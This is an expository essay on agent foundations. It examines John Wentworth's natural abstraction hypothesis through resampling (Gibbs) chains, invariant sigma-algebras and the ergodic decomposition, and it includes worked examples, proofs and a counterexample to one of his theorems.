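# Invariant sigma-algebras of resampling chains as a test for concepts shared across agents

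## The question and the probability theory behind it

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of agents, their goals and their models of the world. One of its open questions is when two minds that learned separately must end up with some of the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in the field, has proposed an approach that represents the world as a list of variables and resamples them one at a time. Each step discards the value of one variable and redraws it from its probability distribution given all the others. The process then moves to another variable and continues indefinitely. Most facts about the starting state are eventually lost. Some may never be, and Wentworth proposes that these are the concepts different minds should share. In probability theory, the collection of facts that survive is called the invariant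 sigma-algebra of the resampling chain.

### Same predictions, different insides

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) pose the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Each learns a probabilistic model of the same environment, and the models agree on every prediction about some observable variables. The models also contain latent variables, quantities that an agent posits to explain what it observes, and these may differ completely between the two models. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who had Bob's concept could work out hers. They assume that both agents divide the observables into the same pieces.

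Agreement on predictions does not show that two agents share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories can match on everything testable and still differ in their internal structure. In an AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave an extreme example of how little good performance alone constrains what happens inside a system. A system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with apparent noise in the middle.

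Yet people do seem to share concepts. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. In the same interview, Wentworth roughly counted the ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and concluded that a brute-force learner would need about two to the power of a million examples. Something must therefore narrow the possible meanings before the baby hears the word. The evidence for artificial systems is less settled. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), a mathematical study of world models, reports that most results find some convergence, some of the time, between models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent remains unclear.

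### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters at a distance. He also proposes that a wide variety of minds, including human ones, will learn roughly these same summaries.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's work by three other researchers, illustrates the intuition with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track how each hair on the cat moves, because noise soon swamps any effect the hairs have. The cat's position and direction have stable effects, and they would matter to almost any other creature in the mouse's place. The review also distinguishes two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis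 is the mathematical claim that these abstractions are functions of information that a system carries in many places. The resampling chain is an attempt to make the mathematical claim exact.

A usable test would take as input only a probability distribution over observable variables, with no information about any agent's internals. It would return a definite variable or report that there is none, and it would get easy cases right, keeping the cat's direction and dropping the hairs. These requirements concern only the world, so to support a conclusion about shared concepts, the test also needs an argument that every agent of some stated kind must carry the variable it returns. This was the weakest part of the early theory. Wentworth said in the interview that the mathematics did not yet address which agents converge, and the reviewers found no theorem that implied any form of universality.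 Wentworth and Lorell have since proved a guarantee for a particular class of variables, which they call natural latents.

The hypothesis, the definition by resampling and the theorems about natural latents are published claims of Wentworth and Lorell. The facts about Markov chains and sigma-algebras are standard probability theory, proved for other purposes. Nobody seems to have published the exact combination of the two, which uses the invariant sigma-algebra itself as the test for a shared concept. Its consequences are derived by applying standard mathematics to Wentworth's proposal, and those derivations are their only support.

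### Events, information and chains

An event is a yes/no statement about how things turned out, such as "the die shows an even number." A model gives each event a probability.

A sigma-algebra is a collection of events closed under "not" and countable "or". This means that if it contains an event, it also contains the opposite event, and if it contains a list of events, it also contains "at least one of these happened". A sigma-algebra can represent a body of information that settles some questions and leaves others open. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells a friend only whether the result is odd or even. The friend can settle "it is even", "it is odd", the certain event and the impossible event, and nothing else. Those four events form a sigma-algebra, which does not contain "it is a six". MacIver (2014) gives the same interpretation more generally, saying that the sigma-algebra generated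 by some functions contains the events one can observe by asking questions only about those functions. Throughout, two events count as the same if they differ only in cases of probability zero.

The conditional distribution of a variable is its distribution once some other information is fixed. Given that a fair die came up even, it shows a two, a four or a six with probability one third each. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. If a die has an unknown bias, a six on the first roll makes a six on the second more likely, because it is evidence that the die favors sixes. Once the bias is known, the first roll doesn't help predict the second, so the two rolls are conditionally independent given the bias.

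Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). *Gibbs sampler and coordinate ascent variational inference* (2020) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity once the other is known. For example, learning whether a fair die came up odd or even cuts six equally likely results to three, so the mutual information between the result and its parity is one bit.

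A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The position of a counter in snakes and ladders is an example, because the next square depends only on the current square and the die roll. A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over the states that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. For example, a pack of cards already in random order is still in random order after another shuffle.

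The central Markov chain in this subject is Gibbs sampling, also called a resampling chain. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by Stuart and Donald Geman, who drew on an analogy between images and lattices of physical particles. Statisticians soon used it to reconstruct images, and then for Bayesian analysis generally. It helps when a joint distribution is too complicated to sample directly but each variable is easy to draw given the rest. For example, one can simulate the weather in ten neighbouring towns by redrawing each town's weather in turn from its distribution given the weather in the other nine.

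That this procedure leaves the joint distribution unchanged is a classical result, which *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) proves in a very general setting. The reason is short. Write X₋ᵢ for all the variables except Xᵢ. The joint distribution factors as

P(X) = P(X₋ᵢ) · P(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ).

Discarding Xᵢ doesn't change the first factor, the distribution of the other variables. Redrawing Xᵢ from its conditional distribution given those variables restores the second factor, so the product of the two is the same joint distribution as before the step.

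A stationary chain keeps the same distribution forever, but it may lose every trace of its starting state or keep all of it. Statisticians want the trace to vanish, because otherwise the samples depend on the starting point. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2009) write in *Trivial intersection of σ-fields and Gibbs sampling* that Gibbs sampling makes no sense unless averages along the chain converge to the true averages. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, the 2022 post that proposed the resampling definition, focuses on the cases statisticians want to avoid, in which some trace of the starting state remains.

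### Mediators and redundant variables

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the observed variables and Λ some further variable, such as an agent's latent. Λ is a mediator if the observed variables are independent of one another given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

The unknown bias of a die is a mediator between its rolls. A complete record of the rolls is also a mediator, because no roll remains uncertain once the record is known. Being a mediator is therefore a weak condition, which a variable can meet even if it contains far too much information.

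Λ is strongly redundant if each observed variable alone determines it, meaning H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. In the approximate version, these entropies only have to stay below some small error. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can read off from any small patch of the bicycle. A variable can meet this condition by containing too little information. For example, a constant is strongly redundant over any set of variables.

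Λ is weakly redundant if the observed variables still determine it after any one of them is removed, meaning that H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) = 0 for every i. For example, if exactly one of three face-down cards is a queen, any two cards reveal the queen's position. A single card reveals it only if that card is the queen, so the position is weakly but not strongly redundant. With only two observed variables, weak and strong redundancy are the same, because removing one variable leaves only one.

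The gap between the two conditions can be wide when there are many noisy variables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contrasts a thermometer with a biased die. The thermometer gives the same reading in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium. With the die, 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1,000, but one roll gives a poor estimate. In the post's numerical check, which uses 24 noisy measurements of one hidden quantity, dropping one measurement loses about 0.03 bits of information about the quantity, while keeping only one loses about 2.14 bits. The usual remedy is to group the variables. The first 500 rolls of the die and the last 500 each give a decent estimate of the bias, so the bias is close to strongly redundant over the two halves.

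### A coin and its record

The smallest example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has two variables, a fair coin flip and a written record of it. Suppose first that the record is always right and the coin came up heads, so the record reads H.

Suppose we discard the coin and redraw it given the record. If the record is H, the coin is heads with probability one, so we draw heads again. If we then discard the record and redraw it given the coin, we get H again for the same reason. Each variable holds the result while the other is missing, so the process can run for a million rounds without changing anything. The event "the coin landed heads" is preserved, and with it one full bit of information about the starting state.

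Now let the record be wrong 10% of the time. The two matching combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatches 0.05 each. A record of H now means heads with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so every redraw, of coin or record, copies the other variable with a 10% chance of error. The first redrawn coin matches the original flip if the original record and the redraw were both right or both wrong:

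0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If a variable matches the original flip with probability p, the next redraw matches it with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point of this rule is one half, and each redraw moves p a fifth of the way towards it. The second redrawn coin matches the original with probability 0.70, the fifth with probability 0.55 and the tenth with probability 0.506. By then about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the original flip is left, and this falls to zero in the limit.

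The faulty record is right nine times in ten and shares about 0.53 bits with the coin, yet the chain conserves none of that information. Information survives indefinitely only if every step copies it perfectly, which is hard for any physical system to do, and how slowly an imperfect copy decays is a separate question.

The theorem of Berti and colleagues confirms both halves of the calculation. For two variables, averages along the chain converge to the true averages exactly when every event that both variables settle has probability zero or one. With the perfect record, both variables settle "the coin landed heads", which has probability one half. (Strictly, "the coin landed heads" and "the record reads H" are different events, but they differ only with probability zero.) The proportion of heads along the chain therefore stays at one or zero, depending on the first flip. With the faulty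 record, the only events that both variables settle have probability zero or one, so the proportion converges to one half.

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe the coin and the record. Alice explains the connection between the two by how the coin fell, and Bob explains it by what the record reads. Both latents are legitimate because, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, either of two observed variables is trivially a mediator between them. If the record is perfect, Alice and Bob have the same concept. If the record is faulty, they still agree on the probability of every combination of coin and record, but their concepts disagree one time in ten, and neither agent can infer the other's concept from their own without error.

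## Resampling as a definition of abstract information

The coin example has only two parts, the coin and one written record. Wentworth begins *Abstractions as Redundant Information* by observing that most things people have words for leave traces in far more places. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core can learn it from any of many pencils, and can then predict what the next one contains. On this view, a good concept stands for information that is present in many parts of the world at once.

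### From redundancy to a random process

Wentworth's definition starts with a base distribution P(X₁, …, Xₙ), which stays fixed throughout, and a starting state X(0) drawn from it. If step t redraws variable i, chosen at random, the new value x′ has probability

P(Xᵢ(t) = x′ | X(t−1) = x) = P(Xᵢ = x′ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ).

The right-hand side involves only the base distribution, so the process adds no assumptions. Wentworth writes X(∞) for the state after arbitrarily many steps, and the abstract information is the information about X(0) that remains in X(∞). The mutual information I(X(0); X(∞)) measures how much remains.

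The chain may keep moving forever without settling on a final state X(∞). For a finite system, we can instead define the amount of information that survives as the limit of I(X(0); X(t)) as t grows. This limit exists because the process is a Markov chain, so I(X(0); X(t)) never increases, and it can't fall below zero.

Wentworth's main example is a gear turning in a gearbox. Each variable lists the approximate positions and velocities of about a hundred atoms in a patch of metal a few nanometres wide. If we discard and redraw one patch, we can still work out how fast the gear turns from the rest of it, so the atoms in the new patch move around the axle at that speed on average. We can't recover the jiggling of the individual atoms this way, so the new patch gets fresh jiggling. After many rounds, the jiggling is unrelated to the original, but the gear turns as fast as before.

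Wentworth says that any one of the little patches gives a precise estimate of the gear's speed, which seems too strong. At room temperature, an iron atom's thermal velocity along any one direction is typically about 200 metres per second. The average over a hundred atoms is therefore still off by about 20 metres per second, which is much more than the speed of a slowly turning gear. But the chain redraws each patch given all the others, and their combined average is extremely accurate. In the earlier terms, the speed is close to weakly redundant over patches this small, and close to strongly redundant only over much larger pieces of metal.

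### The order of the limits

Statisticians know that if every combination of values has positive probability, a finite chain of this kind eventually loses all information about its starting state, as happened with the faulty record. This seems at first to count against the proposal. Wentworth answers that the loss often takes time exponential in the number of variables, and so moves to infinitely large systems, where it may never finish.

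But then there are two infinities, the number of variables and the number of steps. Wentworth shows how they interact with a stick of unknown length L and N independent measurements of it, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. To simplify the algebra, the chain redraws L given all the measurements, then redraws all the measurements given L, and repeats. The new L lands about σ/√N away from the average measurement, and the new average lands about σ/√N away from the new L. These small displacements add up as a random walk, so after T rounds the length has drifted by about

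σ√(2T/N).

With an error of 1 mm and 10,000 measurements, the drift is about 0.14 mm after 100 rounds and 1 mm after 5,000.

Whether the length of the stick survives depends on which limit we take first. If N goes to infinity first, the drift vanishes for every T and the length survives, but if T goes first, the length wanders arbitrarily far and nothing survives. Wentworth says he mostly ignores this problem and hopes a mathematician will clean it up. Tail sigma-algebras offer a way to do this, since they involve infinitely many variables from the outset.

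### The Telephone Theorem

The theorems about resampling grew out of a result Wentworth published in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. In the theorem, information passes through a sequence of Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the two are independent given the blanket. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a distant thermometer only through successive layers of air, and each layer is a blanket around the ones before it.

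The blankets can also be moments in time. In Wentworth's example, each blanket is a snapshot of all the molecules in a closed box of gas. Collisions soon scramble the individual motions, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one snapshot to the next. Physicists use these same quantities to describe a gas.

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the later versions, where each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never increases and is never negative, so it converges to a limit. After enough steps, the remaining information about M₀ therefore passes nearly intact from each version to the next, and the rest has been lost.

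What must two neighbouring messages have in common if the step between them loses nothing at all? Leon Lang, who reviewed the theory with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner in *Natural Abstractions*, answered this for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He proved that I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) exactly when there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability one,

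and f(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀, as g(Mₙ₊₁) does for Mₙ₊₁. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint.

It is enough to prove this for M₀, M₁ and M₂. Because M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, the information in M₁ splits into two parts:

I(M₀; M₁) = I(M₀; M₂) + I(M₀; M₁ | M₂).

If the step from M₁ to M₂ loses nothing, the last term is zero, and M₁ adds nothing about M₀ once we know M₂. For any values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together, it follows that

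P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₁, m₂) = P(M₀ | m₂).

The first equality holds because M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, and the second because the step loses no information. Let f(m₁) be the distribution P(M₀ | m₁) and g(m₂) the distribution P(M₀ | m₂). These agree with probability one, which gives the constraint.

We still need to check that f(M₁) is as informative about M₀ as M₁ itself. Suppose we learn only that f(M₁) is some distribution p. Every value of M₁ compatible with this gives M₀ the distribution p, and so does any average over those values. Knowing f(M₁) is therefore as informative about M₀ as knowing M₁, and the same argument applies to g(M₂). Conversely, if functions with these properties exist, then P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₂) for every possible pair (m₁, m₂), and the same steps in reverse show that no information is lost.

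The functions in this proof are just the predictions one would make about M₀. One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics rather tautological for this reason. Predicting M₀ requires only its conditional distribution, which stops changing in the long run. The proof does not show that the conserved quantity is simple, or that it is anything like a temperature or a volume.

Wentworth's slogan is that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost, but he also describes a loophole. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece and throws the first away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. The nth generation has 2ⁿ strings, so its average length differs from the previous average by only about σ/√(2ⁿ). The variances of these errors add up to σ²(1/2 + 1/4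 + 1/8 + …) = σ², so even after infinitely many generations, the strings together are as good as one measurement of the original with error σ. Successive averages are never exactly equal, but they get closer fast enough for information about the original length to survive. Lang's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a step with no loss. The reviewers later proved a version for the limit.

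### One summary for every direction

The summary in the Telephone Theorem depends on the choice of blankets. Layers of metal spreading out from one tooth of a gear might transmit different information from layers spreading out from another. Wentworth wanted a single summary that works for every choice, and in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* he sketches proofs of two theorems to that effect.

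The first theorem applies when the base distribution factors over a graph, meaning that each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. The distribution of X(∞) given X(0) then factors over the same graph. For the gear, this means that once we know the rotation, the remaining vibrations still pass only between adjacent bits of metal.

For the second theorem, let F(X) contain the values of all the quantities that the chain conserves. Then for every infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets B₁, B₂, … ,

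I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Far-apart parts of the system are independent given the information that resampling conserves. By the Telephone Theorem, information that travels through infinitely many layers must be computable from each layer alone. Because of this redundancy, a resampling step, which changes one variable in at most one layer, leaves the other layers still determining the same information. The chain therefore conserves this information, so F contains it, and nothing else connects the distant layers.

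This argument is persuasive when neighbouring layers share a quantity exactly. For the strings, the equality holds only in the limit, so each redraw shifts a layer's average slightly. Any one shift becomes negligible in later generations, but the shifts from infinitely many redraws might add up, so the order of the limits matters again.

The theorem also does not bound the size of F. Wentworth formally requires F to contain everything in X(0) that helps to predict X(∞). The complete state X(0) meets this condition, and the layers are trivially independent given X(0). The result is therefore useful only if a much smaller F also meets the condition.

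### Where the first proof fails

The second theorem relies on the first, since the blankets in the base distribution must still be blankets after we fix X(0). To prove the first, Wentworth argues that redrawing any variable leaves the limiting distribution unchanged, and that each redraw depends only on the neighbours. Given its neighbours, each variable is therefore independent of all the others. He then applies the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which turns this property of single variables into a factorization over the whole graph.

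The usual form of Hammersley–Clifford requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A finite chain conserves something only if some combinations are impossible, such as "heads" with a record of tails in the coin example. So in finite systems the proof works only when the chain conserves nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a counterexample, but a small one is easy to construct. Six people sit at a round table, each wearing a red, green or blue hat, and no two neighbours have the same colour. All 66 such arrangements are equally likely. Suppose persons 1 and 4 both wear red. Persons 2 and 3 then wear green and blue in either order, and so do persons 5 and 6. All four combinations are equally likely, so the hats on one side of the table are independent of those on the other. Persons 1 and 4 form a Markov blanket between the two sides.

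Suppose we now redraw one hat at a time. If the colours run red, green, blue, red, green, blue, each person's neighbours wear two different colours, so every redraw gives the same colour back. Six arrangements are frozen like this. The chain can move between any two of the other 60, so it conserves whether the starting arrangement was frozen.

Suppose the answer is no, and persons 1 and 4 again wear red. If persons 2 and 3 wear green and blue in that order, persons 5 and 6 must wear blue and green, because green and blue would freeze the arrangement. The colors on one side of the table now determine the colors on the other. Fixing the conserved information has created a dependence across a blanket, so the first theorem is false as stated.

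Wentworth had already given up the proof. *Natural Abstractions* reports that he considered it incorrect and thought a further conjecture built on it was 80% likely to be false. That conjecture said that distributions given the abstract information mostly take a convenient mathematical form, the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution.

The hats example invalidates a step in the proof of the second theorem, but it doesn't refute the theorem itself, which concerns infinitely many blankets. The difficulty may be less serious in infinite systems, where a quantity can survive resampling even if every finite combination of values is possible. The length of the stick does so when N goes to infinity first.

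### Whose probabilities, and how small a summary?

In a comment on the 2022 post, Lang pointed out that the second theorem assumes F without showing how to obtain it. One can let F(x) be the distribution of X(∞) for a chain started at x, if this limit exists. Lang was more worried that the surviving information in an infinite system may itself be infinite, and Wentworth gave no realistic case in which F was small.

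Lang also asked what it means to resample part of the physical world. Resampling a patch of a gear is a hypothetical operation that uses somebody's probabilities for the patch given the rest. If these probabilities belong to a particular observer, the resulting abstractions may depend on that observer too, which would defeat the purpose of a test for concepts that different observers share. He also asked where the variables come from, since a list of pencils already presupposes the concept of a pencil.

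Wentworth came closest to answering the question about probabilities in a reply to another commenter. He said that the calculations take place in a "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expected agents inside that world to be able to usefully measure only its natural abstractions. The probabilities therefore belong to that model, but his expectation, which links the model to real agents, still needs an argument.

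The review by Chan, Lang and Jenner goes further. Wentworth had written that the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant far away, was "now basically proven". The reviewers objected that the theorems don't address the size of the summary. They also noted that F is a single object, which the mathematics doesn't divide into separate concepts. For example, it would contain both the speed and the temperature of a gear.

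Another criticism is that a theory that keeps only information surviving infinitely far away would discard most of the concepts people use. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. The reviewers suspected that the interesting questions are about finite distances, such as whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether the levels blend into each other.

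They also argued that equal information doesn't guarantee a usable translation. Suppose one agent stores X and another stores f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle but infeasible to undo. X and f(X) are equivalent in information theory, but the second agent could never work out X in practice.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth accepted most of this. He agreed about finite distances and about how agents represent information, and conceded that he had been overexcited when he called the claim basically proven. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that deterministic constraints would be few, but now thought this was arguably untrue in general. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that the local structure of physics already favours one way of dividing up the world.

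### The Lightcone Theorem

In May 2023 Wentworth published the Lightcone Theorem, which was meant to avoid infinite limits. The chain starts from the base distribution and runs for T steps, each of which may redraw several variables at once as long as no two of them are neighbours. The theorem states that, for any finite T, any sets of variables in X(T) that lie at least 2T edges apart in the graph are exactly independent given X(0).

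The proof bounds how fast influence can spread. Each redraw uses only the values of neighbouring variables, so the effect of a random draw moves at most one edge per step. After T steps, a variable's value depends on X(0) and on random draws less than T edges away. Two sets of variables at least 2T edges apart therefore depend on separate draws. The proof does not use the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, so it holds even when some combinations of values are impossible.

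However, X(0) describes the whole system, including all the detail that an abstraction should leave out. With T = 0 the theorem is trivial, because X(0) and X(T) are the same state. Wentworth then kept only the part of X(0) that helps to predict X(T). More steps discard more detail, but independence is then guaranteed only at greater distances. He left open how to approximate this summary and how to represent it efficiently.

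Approximate results have been hard to get right. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) redraw the latent variable instead of the observed ones. They start with a latent Λ for which each of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, contains nearly everything that the pair reveals about Λ. They then draw a new latent from its distribution given X₂ alone, and claim that it still nearly has this property. About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that they were wrong. The failed proof had measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lorell (2025) replaced it with the related Jensen–Shannon divergence and proved that redrawing the latent approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation.

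## The invariant sigma-algebra and the ergodic decomposition

Lang objected that Wentworth's second theorem assumes a conserved summary F without showing how to obtain one. For a finite system, standard probability theory provides the summary, and finding it requires only a list of the states with positive probability.

### Invariant events

An event is invariant if a step of the chain never changes whether it is true. More exactly, a set A of states is invariant if the chain never enters or leaves A, ignoring moves and starting states whose total probability is zero. With the perfect record, "the coin landed heads" is invariant. Among the six hat wearers, "the arrangement is frozen" and "the arrangement is frozen and person 1 wears red" are both invariant.

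To show that an event A is invariant, it is enough to check that the chain can't leave A. The joint distribution is stationary, so A has the same probability before and after a step, and if no probability flows out of A, none flows in. The complement of an invariant event is therefore also invariant. So is a countable union of invariant events, because the chain can't leave any event in the union. The invariant events thus form a sigma-algebra, called the invariant sigma-algebra of the chain.

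Newman (2015), in *Ergodic Theory for Semigroups of Markov Kernels*, calls such events "almost invariant", meaning that the exceptions have probability zero, and warns that other writers use the phrase for events that change with a small but positive probability. A stricter definition of invariance allows no exceptions and can give a different collection of events.

### The information in everything but one variable

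This definition depends on how the chain moves. An equivalent description uses only the joint distribution, and it is easiest to derive by treating forecasts geometrically.

Let f be a numerical function of the state with finite variance, such as 1 if the coin is heads and −1 if it is tails. If we know the present state and are about to redraw variable i, our forecast of f after the redraw is its average given all the other variables:

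Eᵢf = E[f | X₋ᵢ].

Now think of functions as vectors, where the squared length of f is ‖f‖² = E[f²]. The squared distance between two functions is then their mean squared difference. Of all the functions that depend only on X₋ᵢ, Eᵢf is the closest to f, just as the foot of a perpendicular is the closest point on a floor to a lamp above it. Mathematicians call this operation an orthogonal projection. Tausz (2010), in *Properties of Conditional Expectation Operators and Sufficient Subfields*, lists the properties that follow. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, and projecting never makes a vector longer. Pythagoras's theorem also holds:

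‖f‖² = ‖Eᵢf‖² + ‖f − Eᵢf‖².

For example, suppose the record is wrong 10% of the time and we are about to redraw the coin. The forecast of f is 0.8 if the record reads H and −0.8 if it reads T. The forecast has squared length 0.64 and the part we can't forecast has squared length 0.36. These add up to 1, the squared length of f.

A chain that picks one of n variables at random and redraws it averages these projections. After one step, the forecast of f is

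Tf = (1/n)(E₁f + … + Eₙf).

Suppose this average leaves f unchanged, so that Tf = f. An average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths, and no projection lengthens f, so

‖f‖ = ‖Tf‖ ≤ (1/n)(‖E₁f‖ + … + ‖Eₙf‖) ≤ ‖f‖.

The two ends are equal, so every ‖Eᵢf‖ must equal ‖f‖. By Pythagoras, f − Eᵢf then has length zero, so f = Eᵢf with probability one. An average of projections therefore fixes a function only if every projection fixes it.

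We can apply this to the function that equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. For this function, Tf = f exactly when A is invariant, and f = Eᵢf exactly when the variables other than Xᵢ settle whether A happened. Write σ(X₋ᵢ) for the events that X₋ᵢ settles, and σ̄(X₋ᵢ) for the same collection together with every event that differs from one of its members only with probability zero. The invariant sigma-algebra 𝓘 is then

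𝓘 = σ̄(X₋₁) ∩ σ̄(X₋₂) ∩ … ∩ σ̄(X₋ₙ).

This is weak redundancy in another notation, so the chain conserves every weakly redundant variable and nothing else. With the three face-down cards, for example, it conserves the queen's position. Wentworth and Lorell switched to strong redundancy in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* because the weak condition gives poor error bounds. But redrawing one variable at a time preserves exactly the weakly redundant information, and with three or more variables this can be more than any one of them contains.

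The formula adds the events of probability zero before taking the intersection, because intersecting first can lose information that the chain conserves. The coin and its perfect record have four combinations, two of which have probability zero, and the events "the coin is heads" and "the record reads H" differ only in those two. The only sets of combinations that the coin alone and the record alone both determine exactly are the empty set and the set of all four, so intersecting first would lose the one bit that the chain conserves. For two variables, Berti and colleagues describe the correct intersection by matching each conserved event to an event about X and an event about Y that, with probability one, either both happen or both fail to happen. This is Wentworth's deterministic constraint f(X) = g(Y), written for events.

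### Where repeated resampling leads

If we know the starting state, our forecast of f after t steps is Tᵗf. As t grows, the forecast converges to E[f | 𝓘], the average of f given the answers to all the invariant questions. Any other knowledge about the starting state eventually becomes useless for prediction.

For two variables redrawn in turn, this follows from John von Neumann's theorem about alternating projections. When two planes cross in a line, we can project any point perpendicularly onto the first plane, project the result onto the second, and keep alternating. The points approach the projection of the starting point onto the line. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (2008) identifies the Gibbs sampler as a special case of this procedure. The functions of X₁ correspond to one plane, the functions of X₂ to the other, and the functions that we can compute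 from either variable alone to the line.

Von Neumann's theorem gives convergence in mean square. *Iterates of conditional expectation operators* (Burkholder and Chow, 1961) proves that for two alternating conditional expectations the forecasts also converge from almost every starting state. *Stochastic alternating projections* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2010) uses this theorem to prove that the Gibbs sampler converges. It also discusses classical estimates of the speed of convergence, which depend on the angle between the two subspaces.

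With the faulty record, the functions of the coin with average zero form one line, and the functions of the record with average zero form another. The cosine of the angle between these lines is 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees and each projection shortens a vector by a fifth. The probability of matching the original flip approached one half at the same rate. With a perfect record the two lines coincide, so projecting from one to the other changes nothing.

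The same limit holds when the chain chooses variables at random, and there can be any number of them. The proof uses a lemma that Tausz gives for any symmetric operator that never lengthens a vector. T is symmetric in the sense that E[(Tf)h] = E[f(Th)] for all f and h. Let aₘ = ‖Tᵐf‖². These numbers never increase, so they converge. By symmetry we can move copies of T from one side of a product to the other, which gives

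‖T²ᵐf − T²ᵏf‖² = a₂ₘ − 2aₘ₊ₖ + a₂ₖ.

As m and k grow, all the terms on the right approach the same limit and cancel. The forecasts after even numbers of steps therefore get arbitrarily close to each other and converge to some function g.

Applying T twice doesn't change g, so applying it once can't shorten g. By the earlier chain of inequalities, every Eᵢ then fixes g. So g depends only on invariant events, and odd numbers of steps lead to the same limit. If h also depends only on invariant events, then E[(Tᵗf)h] = E[f(Tᵗh)] = E[fh] for every t, so E[gh] = E[fh], which is the defining property of E[f | 𝓘].

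*Solidarity of Gibbs Samplers* (2023) points out that a chain that redraws its variables in a random order is reversible, meaning that a recording of it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, while a chain that uses a fixed order is not. But repeated projections in a fixed order also converge to the projection onto the intersection, by Israel Halperin's extension of von Neumann's theorem. The order can therefore change how fast the chain loses information about its starting state, but not which information persists in the long run.

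### Ergodic components

In a finite system, we can split invariant events into smaller ones until no further split is possible. The resulting events are the ergodic components, which divide the support (the set of states with positive probability) into separate regions. The component label K identifies the region that contains the state. Every invariant event is a union of components, up to probability zero, so K determines everything that the chain conserves and can serve as Wentworth's F.

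K has the same value in the starting state and in every later state, so the information they share splits into two parts:

I(X(0); X(t)) = H(K) + I(X(0); X(t) | K).

The convergence result implies that the distribution of X(t) eventually depends on the starting state only through K, so the last term goes to zero. In the limit, the first and last states share exactly H(K) bits, the entropy of the component label. This is one bit for the fair coin with a perfect record. The hats have seven components, because each of the six frozen arrangements is its own component and the other 60 form the seventh, so the chain conserves about 0.67 bits. For two variables, information theorists call H(K) the Gács–Körner common information.

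The probabilities divide along with the states. A stationary distribution is ergodic if every invariant event has probability zero or one. The ergodic decomposition theorem states that every stationary distribution is a mixture of ergodic ones, which in the finite case means

P(x) = Σₖ P(K = k) · P(x | K = k).

*A category-theoretic proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem* (Moss and Perrone, 2022) proves a general version of the theorem for deterministic systems. *Categorical probability spaces, ergodic decompositions, and transitions to equilibrium* (Ensarguet and Perrone, 2023) extends the approach to random processes, which include resampling chains. Newman obtains the ergodic distributions as in the formula above, by conditioning the stationary distribution on the invariant sigma-algebra.

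We can also analyse each component of a resampling chain separately. Since X₋ᵢ determines K, also conditioning on K doesn't change the distribution of Xᵢ given X₋ᵢ. The resampling chain for P(x | K = k) is therefore the original chain run inside component k.

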